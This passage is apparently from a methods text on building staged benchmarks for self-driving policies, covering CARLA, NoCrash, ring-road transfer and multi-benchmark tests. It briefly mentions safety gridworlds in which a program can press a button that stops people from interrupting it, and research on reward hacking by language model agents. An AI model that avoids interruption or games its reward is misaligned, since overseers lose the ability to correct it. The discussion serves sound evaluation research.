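GIGAFLOW needed only eight training maps, so the number of maps is a poor measure of variety. Its maps contain many kilometres of road, while a Waymo scene covers one short stretch. Random starting points, destinations and map distortions also produce new situations on the same streets.

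The value of self-play is less certain. DriveRL can train with copies of itself in the surrounding traffic, but this did little to improve its results on nuPlan. Its developers attribute this to the test, where the other cars follow IDM and a policy doesn't score higher for interacting with them more naturally. Self-play may help more in other traffic, but a benchmark that uses IDM traffic is unlikely to show this.

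The Tartu researchers confirmed that the random reward weights change how vehicles behave. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a vehicle. But they did not train a second policy with fixed weights, so we do not know whether meeting reckless drivers in training made the policy safer around other people's cars.

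None of these results show that a policy can transfer from a gridworld to a traffic simulator. GIGAFLOW's simulator is visually simple, but it already includes randomness, continuous motion and other road users who react, so the move to nuPlan or Waymax mainly changes the roads, the behaviour of the traffic and the scoring. The policy for the toy road could not run in those simulators, because it takes a lane and a cell as input and outputs moves such as "move one lane left" instead of steering angles. The learning method can carry over from a gridworld, but it has to train a new policy from scratch.

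## How to build and read a staged benchmark progression

Researchers who run tests in a sequence of increasingly complex environments, or stages, must decide whether to carry a trained policy from one stage to the next or only the learning method.

### Retraining, carrying a policy over and curricula

A claim that a method "scales to complex environments" could refer to any of three procedures, and each needs different evidence. The first is to retrain the same method from scratch at every stage, as in the comparison of reward penalties in a gridworld and in traffic. The second is to train one policy and test it everywhere without further training, as in GIGAFLOW. The third is a curriculum, in which a policy trains on easy stages first and then on harder ones.

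In the toy-road example, the best policy for reliable lane changes earns −0.73, but its score drops to −2.37 when a quarter of lane changes fail. Q-learning can find a policy that earns −0.97 when retrained on the unreliable road. Retraining therefore recovers 1.40 of the 1.64 points that the old policy lost, and the harder road accounts for only the remaining 0.24. A researcher who tested the old policy without retraining might conclude that Q-learning cannot handle randomness. Retraining alone, however, would not reveal that training on a reliable road produces a fragile policy.

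In a curriculum, Q-learning would start on the unreliable road with the table it had learned on the reliable one. With enough practice it would reach −0.97 with or without this head start, so the final score cannot show whether the easy stage helped. Finding out requires comparing the curriculum policy with one given the same total amount of training on the hard stage alone. Even this comparison only measures how well the curriculum prepares a policy for the hard stage, not how well a policy trained in a simple world copes with a complex one.

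### What a gridworld can rule out

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) test safety on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells because the learning problem is easy and few other factors can confuse the result. They suggest using the grids as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a real, safety-critical setting. They claim much less for passing, because a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, and these grids leave out every problem that comes from complexity.

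In one of the grids, a box blocks the way to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the reward as 45 for the direct route, which pushes the box permanently into a corner, and 43 for a detour that leaves the box movable. A second score, which the program never receives, subtracts 10 for the stuck box, so the direct route scores 35 on it. Leike and colleagues trained two methods, and both ignored whether the box could be moved back.

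Using such a check to pass or fail methods is different from using it to rank them. The χ² penalty on actions ranked last in the gridworld but third in traffic. It still beat the base policy in the gridworld, so a pass/fail check would have kept it.

The grids are still in use, mostly outside driving. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives language models text versions of the grids without describing the goal or the safety concern. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* pairs five grids with realistic text scenarios, such as a database migration, that pose the same safety concerns. Such pairing is a useful way to build a second stage because it keeps the property under test the same while making the surroundings more complex.

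### CARLA's four tasks

The 2017 release of CARLA included its own progression of four tasks: driving straight, taking one turn, navigating to any destination, and doing the same among cars and pedestrians. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested three agents on these tasks. The first was a modular pipeline, in which a neural network labels the road and obstacles in the camera image, hand-written rules choose a path, and a standard controller follows it. The second was an imitation agent that learned from 14 hours of human driving. The third was a reinforcement learning agent that trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving, using A3C, a method that collects experience from several copies of the simulator at once.

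Each agent took all four tasks without retraining, so this progression carries policies over. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Task | Average route, training town | Modular | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Modular, new town and weather | Imitation, new town and weather | Reinforcement learning, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 200 m | 98 | 95 | 89 | 50 | 80 | 68 |
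| One turn | 400 m | 82 | 89 | 34 | 50 | 48 | 20 |
| Navigation | 770 m | 80 | 86 | 14 | 47 | 44 | 6 |
| Navigation with traffic | 770 m | 77 | 83 | 7 | 44 | 42 | 4 |

On the straight road in the training town, the modular pipeline leads, but all three agents are within 9 points of each other. On the last task, imitation learning leads and reinforcement learning succeeds in 7% of runs. Testing only on the straight road would therefore have favored the modular pipeline and made reinforcement learning look like a close competitor.

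Most of the agent's fall from 89% to 7% happened on empty roads. It dropped to 34% when the task included a single turn, and to 14% in free navigation. The last 7-point drop, which came when traffic was added, could be chance. The percentages are consistent with 100 runs per task in the training weather (25 in each of four weather conditions), which would give the difference between 14% and 7% a standard error of about 4 points.

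The routes also get longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to fail. If each 200 metres carried the same risk as the straight task, the imitation agent would succeed on $0.95^2 \approx 90\%$ of 400-metre routes and $0.95^{3.85} \approx 82\%$ of 770-metre routes. It succeeded on 89% and 86%, so length alone could explain its decline. For the reinforcement learning agent, the same calculation gives 79% and 64%, far above the measured 34% and 14%, so this agent had a problem with turning.

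The definition of success also matters. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time, even if it hit something on the way. In the training town with traffic, the modular pipeline drove 16.4 km between collisions with other cars and the imitation agent 3.3 km, although the imitation agent had the higher success rate. The reinforcement learning agent drove 0.6 km between such collisions, less than the length of an average route.

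### Three measures and where they mislead

The simplest summary of such a table is the share of performance an agent keeps, which is its success rate on the last task divided by its success rate on the first.

Another is the rank correlation between two stages, which measures how well the order of the agents at one predicts their order at the other:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

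$n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks. $\rho$ is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. In CARLA's training conditions, the modular and imitation agents swap places between the first and last tasks, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. This means very little with three agents, because half of all possible orders give 0.5 or more. $\rho$ also ignores the size of the differences between the agents' scores. It would still be 0.5 if reinforcement learning had ended at 76% instead of 7%.

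The third measure subtracts a baseline's change from the agent's change. If $S_1$ and $S_4$ are the agent's success rates on the first and last tasks, and $B_1$ and $B_4$ are the baseline's, then

$$D = (S_4 - S_1) - (B_4 - B_1)$$

The baseline's change estimates how much harder the last task is for all methods, and $D$ is the change that remains after subtracting that estimate. The next table uses the modular pipeline as the baseline.

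| Agent | Share kept, training conditions | $D$, training conditions | Share kept, new town and weather | $D$, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 77/98 = 79% | – | 44/50 = 88% | – |
| Imitation | 83/95 = 87% | −12 + 21 = +9 | 42/80 = 53% | −38 + 6 = −32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7/89 = 8% | −82 + 21 = −61 | 4/68 = 6% | −64 + 6 = −58 |

By both measures, imitation is more robust than the modular pipeline in the training conditions but much less robust in the new town and weather. Even so, the two finish almost level in the new conditions, with imitation at 42% and the modular pipeline at 44%. The modular pipeline lost less of its performance there because it was already failing half of its straight runs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that its perception often could not find the road in those conditions, which makes the whole system fail.

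A policy can therefore keep a high share of its score because its starting score was low, and $D$ is hard to interpret when the baseline fails for reasons specific to it. Measuring small values of $D$ reliably also takes many runs. With 100 runs per task, the +9 for imitation has a standard error of about 6 points. Reports should always include the raw scores alongside these measures.

### NoCrash changes only the traffic

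*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark that removes two of these weaknesses. NoCrash uses the same 25 pairs of start and end points in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic, so route length and turns no longer change between stages. Any collision above a fixed force ends the run as a failure.

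The table gives the percentage of successful runs for five agents that learn from recorded driving. CIL is the conditional imitation learning method from 2017. CILR uses a larger network, and CILRS also predicts the car's speed from the image. CAL first estimates a few quantities that matter for driving, and MT also learns to label the parts of the image.

| Conditions and traffic | CIL | CAL | MT | CILR | CILRS |
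|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: empty | 79 | 81 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Training: regular | 60 | 73 | 54 | 72 | 83 |
| Training: dense | 21 | 42 | 13 | 28 | 42 |
| New town and weather: empty | 24 | 25 | 57 | 66 | 90 |
| New town and weather: regular | 13 | 14 | 32 | 54 | 56 |
| New town and weather: dense | 2 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 24 |

The empty town is the easiest stage and takes the least compute to run, but in the training conditions the ranking of policies there is a poor guide to their ranking in dense traffic, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (ties share a rank). The correlation between regular and dense traffic is 0.97, so an intermediate stage with a few cars would have predicted the final ranking almost perfectly.

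In the new town and weather, results on the empty stage predict results on the dense one much better, with a correlation of 0.9. This is likely because many agents already fail there on empty roads, and an agent that cannot follow an unfamiliar road does badly regardless of traffic.

The older benchmark hid large differences in how agents reacted to traffic, because its task with traffic had fewer cars than NoCrash's dense traffic and did not count a collision as a failure. On that older task, in the training conditions, CAL succeeded in 83% of runs and MT in 81%. In NoCrash's dense traffic, they scored 42% and 13%.

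NoCrash also shows that two difficulties together can lower a score by more than the sum of their separate effects. For CILRS, regular traffic alone lowers the score by 14 points, and the new town and weather alone lower it by 7. With both, CILRS scored 56%, compared with the 76% it would have scored if the losses had added up.

### From a ring road to a motorway

A progression can also cross from one kind of simulation to another. In *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained policies on a single-lane ring road and tested them on a model of a one-mile section of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. The policy controls the acceleration of a few automated vehicles to prevent stop-and-go waves. The other vehicles on the ring are IDM cars.

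The researchers expected two differences between the ring and a motorway to matter. When a car brakes on a small ring, the disturbance travels round back to that car, so the policy can learn to respond to the effects of its own braking. The ring also has only one lane, so no cars cut in.

A larger ring weakens the echo but is harder to learn on, because it needs more automated vehicles. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore trained a policy with a curriculum that started with one automated vehicle on a ring of length $L$, continued with two on a ring of length $2L$, and kept extending the ring in this way. They represented lane changes by randomly removing cars and inserting others midway between two cars.

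This study keeps the curriculum separate from the transfer test. Policies trained without the curriculum did well on small rings but struggled on larger ones, while those trained with it stayed close to the ideal traffic speed. The researchers then ran the policies on the motorway without further training. Traffic stood still for less time with policies trained on larger rings, up to the ring size at which the echo no longer mattered. Random lane changes in training also helped, but far too many slowed the motorway traffic.

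The policies could move from the ring to a motorway because their observations mean the same thing in both places. Each policy observes the vehicle's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, over several time steps. A policy that had received its position on the ring could not have used that number on a motorway.

### One policy on several benchmarks

Recent studies often test one policy on several existing benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues used RoG-DAgger to retrain SimLingo on its own mistakes, then tested the retrained policy on Bench2Drive, Longest6 v2 and Fail2Drive. Longest6 v2 has routes about ten times as long as Bench2Drive's and penalises driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

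Penalties multiply along a route, so the driving score falls on longer routes even if the car drives just as well. As a rough check, we can treat a long route as ten short ones and raise the Bench2Drive score, written as a fraction, to the tenth power.

| Model | Bench2Drive: driving score | Expected on routes ten times as long | Longest6 v2: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 24 | 7 |
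| SimLingo | 85.1 | 20 | 22 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 18 | 23 |
| RoG-DAgger | 90.3 | 36 | 44 |

HiP-AD beats SimLingo by 1.7 points on Bench2Drive but trails it by 15 on Longest6 v2. HiP-AD scores far lower on Longest6 v2 than the longer routes alone would predict, so something else about that benchmark is particularly hard for it.

RoG-DAgger doubled SimLingo's score on Longest6 v2, from 22 to 44, but raised it by only 5.3 points on Bench2Drive. Most of the doubling could be the same improvement repeated ten times, rather than a special benefit for long routes, because the rough calculation predicts a rise from 20 to 36.

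Fail2Drive allows a better comparison because it pairs familiar routes with shifted ones. From familiar to shifted routes, SimLingo's success rate drops by 24.3 points (79.3% to 55.0%) and RoG-DAgger's by 14.0 (80.0% to 66.0%). With SimLingo as the baseline, $D$ is +10.3. RoG-DAgger's success rate on the familiar routes is only 0.7 points higher than SimLingo's, so better driving in general does not explain this gain.

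The baseline is not perfectly matched because Zhong and colleagues replaced SimLingo's vision-language network with a newer one before the extra training. They report comparable performance in preliminary tests, but some of the 10.3 points could come from the new network. They tested the contribution of each part of their method only on Bench2Drive, where removing any one of three parts lowered the success rate by between 3.7 and 4.6 points, so we don't know which part helps on unfamiliar obstacles.

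KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) runs one policy on six benchmarks without changing its weights. The policy comes with the software package py123d_garage, has 68 million parameters and drives using a front camera. It trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in under a day on eight GPUs.

KE:SAI reports that its policy performs on par with the best comparable policy on each benchmark. Comparable policies are those that only imitate human driving, without closed-loop fine-tuning or tuning for a particular benchmark, which excludes methods like RoG-DAgger. The comparison is still demanding, because a single policy has to match a different policy on each benchmark.

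Training had three phases, which resemble a curriculum but change the network's inputs and tasks instead of the environment. The network first learned to perceive the road, then learned to drive with its own speed as an input, and received target points along the route only in the last phase. Even then, the program removed each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples ($0.91^3$) contained none. This was meant to keep the policy from steering towards the points without looking at the road. According to KE:SAI, this order worked better than supplying target points from the start with the same amount of computation, which is the comparison needed to evaluate a curriculum.

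Results on six benchmarks are less independent if the benchmarks share data with the training set. About 124 of the training hours came from nuPlan and another 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes, so a good score in AlpaSim is weaker evidence of transfer than a good score in an unrelated simulator. The team also ran more than 50 experiments to develop its recipe. If it chose between versions by their scores on these benchmarks, it could have fitted the recipe to them without training on them. KE:SAI published the experiment log, including the failures, so others can check whether this happened.

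### Tuning, training budgets and seeds

Testing a method in a gridworld takes minutes, while a realistic simulator can take days, so the early stages tend to get more tuning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that researchers often try around 50 settings per environment for methods like A3C. That was too slow in CARLA, so they chose settings from earlier papers and from experiments in a simpler maze. Some of the A3C agent's poor performance may come from settings that did not suit driving.

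Retuning at every stage removes this disadvantage but changes what the progression measures. Leike and colleagues kept Rainbow's settings the same on every grid but adjusted the other method's randomness from grid to grid. If a method only works after such adjustments, the effort of finding them should be reported with the result. A fair compromise is to allow the same number of tuning trials at every stage and also report the score with unchanged settings.

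There is no single way to make training budgets equal. CARLA's reinforcement learning agent trained for 10 million steps, which gave it about 20 times as much driving experience as the imitation agent but is still little for reinforcement learning. More data also does not always help. On NoCrash, Codevilla and colleagues got their best results in most conditions with only 10 of their 100 hours of recordings.

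Later work has shown how much the 2017 result depended on these choices. The agent in *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) was almost perfect on NoCrash at every level of traffic, and it did best when it received a few numbers describing the situation instead of camera images. CaRL later did well on much longer CARLA routes after 300 million training steps. Charraut and colleagues report near-best results on several planning benchmarks with policies trained by self-play on CARLA's maps. The 7% came from one algorithm that used camera images, with little training and little tuning, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

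Chance in training also matters more at each stage. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS 12 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. With a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, the success rate varied by 4% in the empty town, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic, by their measure of spread. Without pretraining, the figures were 23%, 26% and 42%. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one often ran into other vehicles and the other tended to stop for no reason.

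Three seeds might be enough on an empty road but far too few in dense traffic. CILRS beat CILR by 14 points in dense traffic, but a gap of that size could come from variation between seeds.

Researchers can also make a method look more reliable by reporting only its better runs. Leike and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter. If 5 of 20 runs scored 0 and the others 50, dropping those 5 would raise the average from 37.5 to 50 and hide that one run in four fails. Codevilla and colleagues report the best of five seeds in their table for the older CARLA benchmark.

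### Failing before the test begins

A policy can fail a stage before it reaches the difficulty the stage is meant to test. In the new town and weather, CIL succeeded in 24% of runs on empty roads and 2% in dense traffic. We cannot tell how well it reacts to other cars, because it usually fails even on empty roads. CARLA's reinforcement learning agent has the same problem. Its drop from 6% to 4% when traffic is added is no sign of robustness, because a score that low has little room to fall.

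The reverse mistake is to take incompetence for safety. One of the safety gridworlds has a button that stops people from interrupting the program. A safe program does not press it, but neither does a program that has learned nothing and bumps into a wall for 100 steps. Similarly, a car that never pulls out at a junction never causes a crash there.

Both mistakes become visible if each difficult stage has a control stage that is the same except for the difficulty. NoCrash's empty town is the control for its traffic stages. If a policy fails the control stage, its result on the difficult stage should not count as evidence about that difficulty. For safety tests, the score should also require the policy to complete the task, as the hidden score in the gridworlds does.

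### Changing one factor at a time

A designer can build the stages inside one simulator and separately switch on each of the five differences between a gridworld and traffic.

| Difference | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Every command has its full effect | Some commands fail, or road friction varies unseen |
| Continuity | Vehicles move by whole cells, with a few fixed manoeuvres | Exact positions and continuous steering |
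| Other road users | Cars that follow fixed paths | Cars that react to the ego vehicle |
| New situations | Test on the training roads | Test on held-out roads and new kinds of obstacle |
| Imperfect reward | Train on the test score itself | Train on a proxy and test on the same score as before |

The reference stage has all five factors off. Five stages each turn on one factor, one stage turns on all five, and the last five each turn on all but one. This makes 12 stages, compared with 32 for every possible combination. With three methods and five training seeds per method, that is 180 training runs instead of 480.

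At each stage, the designer retrains every method and, unless continuity is on, also tests the policy from the reference stage. A rule-based planner and a stationary car are useful baselines at every stage. The planner's score indicates roughly how much harder the stage is, and the stationary car's score is what a policy can earn by doing nothing.

The designer should fix the score, the number of training steps and the number of tuning trials before the first run. KE:SAI describes a similar practice for whole research fields, the common task framework, which combines shared development data, a defined test procedure, held-out test data and a public leaderboard. With 200 test runs per policy, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. More test runs would reduce this error, but only training with more seeds shows how much results vary between training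 runs.

Suppose a method succeeds in 95% of runs at the reference stage, in at least 90% with any single difference on, and in 40% with all five on. No single difference lowers success by more than five points, so a progression that stopped after the single changes would not reveal the drop to 40%. If success rises to 85% when only reacting traffic is switched off, and stays below 50% when only one of the other differences is switched off, then the method's main problem is with reacting traffic, but only in combination with other differences. The designer would next test reacting traffic paired with each of the other four differences, which takes four more stages.
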